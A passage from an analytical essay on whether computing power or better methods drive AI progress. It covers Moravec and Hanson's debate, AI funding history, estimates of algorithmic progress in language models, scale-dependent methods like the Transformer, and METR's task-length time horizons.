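Moravec calculated the effect of firing most researchers and moving the equipment from 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1%. Each remaining site would have 100 times the computing power. With speeds doubling every year, that is a lead of log₂(100) = 6.6 years, or about seven. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still work by Moravec's logic, since a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers gives each of them ten times as much, a lead of more than three years at the same doubling rate. Moravec then accepted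 that other bottlenecks would appear in such extreme cases, but maintained that computing power was the main constraint at the time. He expected commercial competition to find the best balance between computing power and researchers, or "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought progress there depended on computer speed, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained. If they were right, Moravec found a link between hardware and progress only because he had chosen fields where progress depended on hardware.

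There is some evidence for this. In 1965 Stanford researchers began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from rules that chemists supplied. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), it rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of compounds. Programs like it became a commercial success in the 1980s, even though typical AI computers had not become faster. Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator on Moravec's paper, noted that Japan's "fifth generation" project had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and that the project had achieved little.

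The history of speech recognition, however, suggests that growth in computing capability mattered more than its distribution. In the early 1970s most teams tried to give their programs knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, then graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, used only statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another, and their program soon began to outperform the others. They then moved to IBM, where their program could recognize continuous speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words but took about an hour per sentence. If a sentence lasts five seconds, keeping up with a speaker would have required a computer about 700 times as fast. In 1993 the Bakers realized that desktop computers would soon be fast enough, and in 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, released a program for continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000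 words.

Speech recognition turned out to need a statistical method and a faster computer, rather than the knowledge that most of its researchers thought it lacked. Moravec had noticed more generally that the best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully written by hand, but at 100 MIPS a program could adjust itself to examples better than a programmer could. Language models later went much further, learning from text a great deal that earlier researchers had tried to enter by hand. In such cases computing power can replace some of the knowledge people would otherwise supply, which makes Hanson's distinction less sharp than it looked in 1998. But computing power alone was not enough for speech recognition, because the Bakers also had to choose an approach that most of their colleagues did not share.

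The board game go, which Duch cited as a problem where speed was not enough, also needed both more computing power and better methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, by Thompson and colleagues' estimate, and it used neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

### A model with 1,000 researchers

Ten days after his first reply, Moravec wrote down a simple model of the choice between people and computers. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation, which starts at 100 MIPS. The cost of computing halves every year, and an AI with full human abilities needs 100 million MIPS on one machine.

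Moravec based that requirement on the human retina. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, thought the true figure might be up to 100 times higher. At one doubling a year, an error of that size would shift every date in the model by about seven years but would not change the comparison between plans.

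With 1,000 researchers and a workstation each, the project costs $200 million a year. The machines have to become a million times as powerful, which takes log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 doublings, so AI arrives in about year 20. Moravec then fired some of the researchers and gave their computing budgets to the others. Half as many researchers with twice the computing each would be one doubling ahead, and so on:

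| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Moravec's year of success | Researcher-years of work by then | Year of success if saved salaries also buy computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 | 18.3 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 | 12.3 |

Moravec did not count the saved salaries as money for computers. Firing 500 people frees $50 million in salaries as well as $50 million in computing budgets, so the other 500 could each have three times the original computing power instead of twice. With 10 researchers, each could have 199 times the original. The last column shows that spending the salaries this way would bring success up to about a year sooner.

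The fourth column shows a more serious problem. Ten people would have to make all the necessary discoveries in 140 researcher-years, when the original group had 20,000. The model does not relate the number of discoveries to the number of people, so it gives only the date when the hardware would be ready.

If the discoveries take 10,000 researcher-years, however fast the computers are, a group of about 530 people on Moravec's budget would have its discoveries and hardware ready at the same time, in year 19. A smaller group would still be working on the discoveries when its hardware was ready, and a larger one would have to wait for hardware. Concentrating the computers would gain only a year. If the discoveries take 1,000 researcher-years instead, the best group has about 63 people and succeeds in year 16. The best distribution of computing therefore depends on how many researcher-years the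 discoveries take, which nobody knew.

Moravec did not believe that the smallest group could succeed. He compared AI research to evolution, which progresses through a great deal of trial and error, and wrote that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a good argument for spreading computers widely, and it weakens his complaint about the years when the field did so.

### Why Hanson asked for a production function

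Hanson replied that the model was only a start. It needed the number of trials required for success, the cost of each trial, and a production function giving the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any computer speed. With those and a forecast of hardware prices, one could calculate the best plan.

A simple function of this kind would be

R = N^λ·M^μ

Here R is the rate of discovery, N is the number of researchers and M is the computing power that each one has. The exponents λ and μ measure how strongly discovery responds to each. If the total computing power C is fixed, then M = C/N, and the equation becomes

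R = C^μ·N^(λ − μ)

Spreading the computers among many people is better when λ is larger than μ, and concentrating them is better when μ is larger. Suppose λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.25. Replacing 1,000 researchers with 10 who each have 100 times the computing power would then multiply the rate of discovery by 100^(−0.5), or one tenth. If the values were swapped, the same change would make discovery ten times as fast. We can't tell from Moravec's history of the field which case is closer to the truth, because it has no measurements of R and no count of researchers.

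Hanson also noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all AI research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough. Few people would accept that plan, because research has steps that depend on one another and newcomers need someone to learn from, neither of which Moravec's model takes into account.

The commentator David Villa asked why nobody would invest $20 million or more in a supercomputer for AI. Moravec answered that the project would need at least hundreds of millions of dollars and might bring human-level AI only a few years sooner, since computing power grows in proportion to spending but exponentially over time. He preferred to wait for cheaper machines. His position combined the two views. He thought that AI advanced only as fast as its programs got more computing power, as the resource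 view suggests, but he expected computing power itself to keep growing whatever AI researchers did.

He had been more ambitious in 1974, when he estimated that human-level AI needed a trillion operations a second. He thought a project on the scale of Apollo could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new processors, for a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s he had raised his estimate to 100 trillion operations a second. If the later figure is right, the project would have produced a machine 100 times too slow, though probably far better than any that AI researchers had in the 1980s.

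### The funding of AI before 2000

The money available per machine for AI research fell about a thousandfold between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, as fast as computing became cheaper. Moravec described this as a fall in the money available for AI, but there was no such fall in total funding.

Most early AI funding came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In 1969 Congress restricted the military to funding research with a direct military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report on AI for the British research council, and ARPA soon moved money out of robotics. It also ended its $3 million-a-year speech recognition programme after five years. According to Technology's Stories, ARPA cut AI funding from about 1970 because researchers had failed to keep their promises.

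The cuts were probably milder than this suggests. According to the National Research Council, ARPA's money for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" in this period, although the agency began to demand more reports and more practical results. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that any cuts mainly hurt a few elite laboratories while the field kept growing. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group for AI had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. If total funding had stayed level and the number of researchers had grown as fast as the membership, money per researcher would have fallen by almost two thirds. Many of the new members were probably not full-time AI researchers, so the real fall may have been smaller. But the growing number of researchers explains the falling budget per machine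 at least as well as the cuts do.

Moravec's account of AI funding fits the 1980s even less well. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, while a typical researcher still used a computer that ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec put the price of a large supercomputer in 1998 at around $20 million. The 1988 budget could have bought 13 at that price, so his statement that AI never had enough money for one cannot be right for these years. The government chose to spend most of the money in other ways, and about 60% of the Strategic Computing money went to industry. The programme did try to develop faster parallel computers, but Moravec's trouble with the Connection Machine suggests that buying faster computers before they became common was harder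 than their list prices implied.

A sharper downturn came at the end of the decade. Companies had been selling expensive computers designed for LISP, AI's main programming language, but cheaper workstations undercut them and the market collapsed in 1987. The following year, Strategic Computing stopped new spending on AI, according to *AI winter*. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

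AI programs still improved quickly in the same years. If AI budgets had set the pace, progress should have been fast in the late 1980s and slow in the 1990s. The timing therefore supports Moravec's emphasis on the computing power available to each program, though it is not conclusive, because research can take years to produce results. Speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, two of his examples of progress in the 1990s, had been goals of Strategic Computing, and DARPA kept paying for speech research through most of the decade. But the faster computers owed little to AI funding by then. Chip companies had developed them for offices and homes, and AI researchers could buy them for a few thousand dollars each.

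## Language models: how much came from computing power and how much from better methods

In the 1990s, AI researchers gained computing power mostly by waiting for faster computers. From about 2010, they also spent far more on each program. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Over the twelve years from 2012, that rate compounds to more than 20 million-fold growth, compared with 64-fold for transistor counts that double every two years.

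Much of this compute went into language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These are some of the largest of their time:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

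Growth in the computing power used to train the ten largest models of any kind slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch tentatively suggests that earlier experiments had been small compared with the hardware researchers could already get, so they scaled up quickly until they needed large clusters of dedicated chips. Language models started with less computing power, which grew more than ninefold a year until about mid-2020, when the largest caught up with the rest of the field.

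Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together these give 5.2-fold growth a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures for the largest language models since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for one quarter. Some of the spending went on longer training runs, to which Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018. If spending had stayed level, a 49% improvement each year would have raised training compute 11-fold in six years, instead of roughly 10,000-fold.

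However, this surge is a poor natural experiment. Companies increased their spending largely because earlier models had worked well, so the growth in compute is partly a result of the progress that people use it to explain.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they fit an equation relating performance to compute and date, then calculate how much less compute a model needs to reach the same level a year later.

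Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put performance on a single scale, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly on any one benchmark, or standard test. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team chose the values of C, D and α that best fitted all the scores together, and then related capability to training compute F:

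C = k·ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k is hard for the same reason that telling Wright's law from Moore's law is hard. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other in a regression. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within each of Meta's LLaMA families, because Meta trained each family with a single set of methods. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by 0.39 (0.168 × ln(10)).

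With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model. Among frontier models (the most capable at their release), b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants to match last year's capability can therefore let k·ln F fall by 0.297, which divides the compute by exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9.

The same numbers give a rough answer to the question of compute against methods. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods supplied a little over half of the rise and growing compute the rest. But the answer depends heavily on which family provides k:

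| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

If k is low, extra compute improves performance little, and better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range of estimates runs from no saving in compute to a 50-fold saving each year.

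Like the time trend in the wartime data, b is a residual. It rises with anything that improves models other than the compute used to train them, including data that companies bought and experiments that themselves used a great deal of compute. Tadepalli (2026) emphasizes the compute used in experiments in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

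The best-known earlier estimate is lower. In 2024 Anson Ho and others examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by how well each one predicted text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three. An estimate for image recognition is similar, with a halving every nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year.

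*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. Scher measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. For each level on a capability index, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 each year for the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average of the levels.

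One critic objected that two inefficient models, xAI's Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, were the main cause of this result. Their developers had probably used enormous compute to make up for weak methods, so a later developer could match them with far less. When Scher left both models out, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. The spread between levels is a better reason for caution, since the compute needed fell twofold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold a year at another.

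The estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| What stays fixed | Models | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model predicts text | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Benchmark capability | The most capable models, up to 2025 | 6-fold |
| Benchmark capability | The models with the best methods for their date, up to 2025 | 9-fold |
| Benchmark capability | The cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

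Unlike the leader, a developer that is catching up knows that the capability is achievable, and it can train a small model on a larger model's answers. The total then leaves out the larger model's compute. Newer models also tend to do more computation when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. Scher's figure may be about right for how fast the training compute needed for an existing capability falls, but it probably overstates how fast better methods alone would improve the most capable models.

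### Methods that pay off only at large scale

All of these estimates treat a year of better methods as worth the same to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), when they tried to trace the sources of the gains. The 2024 study implied that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed one improvement at a time from a small, modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

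The methods also produced a smaller gain together than their separate results implied. Multiplying those results predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data and for methods that the team had not tested, the total was below 100-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

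The team answers that a few methods are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with the compute used. The most important is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. An older type of network, the LSTM, reads a text word by word and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types in a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two trends gives a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models, and even an early Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2023 models.

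The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then a physicist working with OpenAI, and others published a rule that strongly favoured larger models. A developer following it with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, or tenfold each in this example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the old rule as the one exception to researchers' generally good choice of settings for Transformers. The difference hardly matters for small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 3.7-fold by 2023.

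All the changes that did not depend on scale contributed another factor of 2.6. Together, the three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger, perhaps because the team ran no experiments on training data.

These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A small error in the LSTM's trend would greatly change the result, and better settings might have narrowed the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The experiments directly showed the gap widening with scale, so that finding is much firmer than the estimate of the gap's size in 2023.

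Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which a model uses only some of its parts for each word. Suppose the design is worth a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the advantage grows by the same ratio with every tenfold increase in compute, that ratio is (4/1.1)^(1/5) = 1.29:

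| Training compute (operations) | Advantage of the new method | Compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 10^21 | 1.4 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 10^23 | 2.4 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

A company that adopts the method at 10^20 operations and then increases its compute fivefold a year will reach 10^25 after about seven years. An analyst comparing its models with models trained with the old method will measure algorithmic progress of 20% a year over that period, although nobody has invented anything since the start. A university that stays at 10^20 operations gains 10% when it adopts the method and nothing afterwards.

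Gundlach and colleagues' estimates also show that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, which means no yearly progress. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain from better methods could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would provide.

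This exaggerates the measured rate of progress much less in a comparison over one year than in a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Last year's methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new methods at last year's 10^25 operations, they might look 2.5 times as efficient.

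Some methods help more at larger scale, which makes it hard to divide the credit between compute and ideas. Without the invention of the Transformer, the compute of 2023 would have achieved far less. But most of the Transformer's value appeared only after companies paid for much larger training runs, and a researcher with a small computer might have seen little reason to prefer it. In this respect the evidence favours the resource view, since spending on compute also sped up algorithmic progress.

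### Has the best performance at a given compute improved?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that on most tasks, the scores of models with the same training compute hardly rose from year to year. They should have risen every year if better methods were steadily reducing the need for compute. The team gathered results for about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the models of one period, marking the score that only the top 2% exceed at a given level of compute, and counted how many models from the next period scored above it.

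On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. Mathematics was the clear exception, with newer models repeatedly scoring above the old boundary. Instruction following showed a smaller shift. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the boundary over the whole period is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on the instruction-following test.

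The test could easily have missed a gradual improvement in methods, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that compute sets the limit on most tasks. The periods after June 2024 lasted only three months each. If methods improve threefold a year, three months of progress is worth as much as 32% more compute, which would barely move the boundary. The test also did not depend much on compute. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6% on later models, compared with 2.2% for the curve.

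The exception for mathematics probably comes from how companies train models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Companies then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Zhang and colleagues counted only pretraining compute. They found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge, but those models were well below it in mathematics and instruction-following. So the boundary moved on the two benchmarks where later training helped most. The main test also covered only models whose weights anyone can download, and the leading companies may have had better methods that they kept secret.

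### Kaplan's figures for the Claude models

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, as a basis for limits on AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 operations in training.

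That is less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run in its records, which xAI had finished by mid-2025. A more than fivefold reduction in compute in about a year is consistent with the sixfold estimate. But Grok 4, like Grok 3, may have been inefficient for its date, so the comparison could overstate how much Anthropic's methods improved on earlier ones.

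backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the statement's figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that because the statement is about "most" models, Anthropic's largest ones could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan's comparison of loss with capability gives a better idea of what the new methods are. The last column below is a score on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

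| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |

The companies measured loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than either model, yet it scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The companies' models ran under different test settings, but the scale that Ho and colleagues built from public benchmarks ranks the three OpenAI models in the same order, with GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5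 at 2.09 and o3 at 2.51. A fall in loss also doesn't translate into capability at a fixed rate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, while its capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

Reinforcement learning also seems to have made the overall curve steeper. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the frontier on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The growth rate of training compute did not more than double over the same period, so a new method is the likelier explanation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change improved models as much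 as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but made them considerably more expensive to use.

Anthropic may have needed large resources even if its individual training runs were modest. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Much of this presumably pays for running Claude for customers, but Kaplan also lists experiments and producing artificial training data as major uses.

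### How far the findings conflict

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) contrasts most sharply with Kaplan's statement, concluding that compute has driven most progress at the frontier. Over the period it covers, the compute of frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made compute only 7.5 times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods account for about a fifth of the combined gain.

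Some of this disagreement comes from what each side counts. The paper separates shared methods from those of individual developers, and finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. If Anthropic keeps improving its unpublished methods, Kaplan will see rapid algorithmic progress that does not appear in the shared trend. The paper also finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. This fits Scher's high estimate for models that are catching up, and is compatible with compute driving most of the progress at the frontier.

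The estimates based on text prediction end in 2023, before reasoning models existed, while Kaplan was describing models from 2026. Whether a field depends more on compute or on new methods can change from one period to the next.

Errors in the compute figures may explain a further part. Outside researchers have to estimate how much compute companies used, and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says people often overestimate it for Claude. Overestimates hide algorithmic progress. In Ho and colleagues' equation, if a new model used only a third of the compute that researchers assumed, its b should be higher by 0.168 × ln(3) = 0.18, or about seven months of progress at their measured rate. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because the curves Kaplan published show loss and capability but not the compute behind each model.

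The remaining disagreement is about the future. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, because the most valuable methods gain their advantage from scale. Both could be partly right, since Kaplan is talking about the size of one run, and a company can keep its runs small while spending more and more on experiments.

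Even if Kaplan is right, the result would not favour the strong underlying-trend view. Better methods come from researchers, and companies have been hiring them quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites annual growth of about 23% in research and engineering staff across the sector, and of roughly 140% in total headcount at AI laboratories since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. As with computer chips, a steady rate of improvement may have required growing effort. A proper test would need a period in which capability kept rising while a company's staff and total compute stayed level, and no leading AI company has had one.

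## The length of tasks AI can complete: a trend over time and what slower computing growth would do to it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, defined as the time they take a human expert. It uses this measure because benchmark scores and training losses do not show how much work an AI system could take over from a person. Task length grew nearly exponentially for several years. Compute also grew steadily over those years, so we cannot tell from the trend alone what would happen if compute growth slowed.

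### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1/(1 + (t/H)^s)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter than those at 50%, which corresponds to s = 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour ones.

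The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, not by how long the AI works on it, which is usually several times less. The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone already familiar with the code would need less time. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

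### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks that take people about 50 minutes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that this task length, called the 50% horizon, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had few models to judge from.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14:

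| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, while 89 days means 17-fold. The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models. Some of the apparent speed-up since then comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. But the original tasks also show a faster trend since 2024.

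The fast trend continued through 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. On the seven-month trend, models would not have gone from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours until early 2028. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40.

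The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI found it in three measures of capability that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but not in WeirdML V2, a test whose format companies had not focused on in reinforcement learning. This gives some support to the resource view, since skills improved fastest where companies directed their training. But companies chose those areas partly because a computer can check the answers automatically, which makes it easy to reward a model for good ones. How easily answers can be checked depends on the kind of work, and money cannot easily change it.

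### Why the horizon is getting hard to measure

A test can measure a model's limit only if it contains enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

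Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and used estimates for the rest. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", describes METR's next update, which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task asked models to design tests that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs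 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at such work. A year earlier, every model fell clearly below METR's standard for test design, while Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline. It is hard to calculate a doubling time for this progress because METR has few tasks of this kind and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

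These problems affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because a constant error shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check that.

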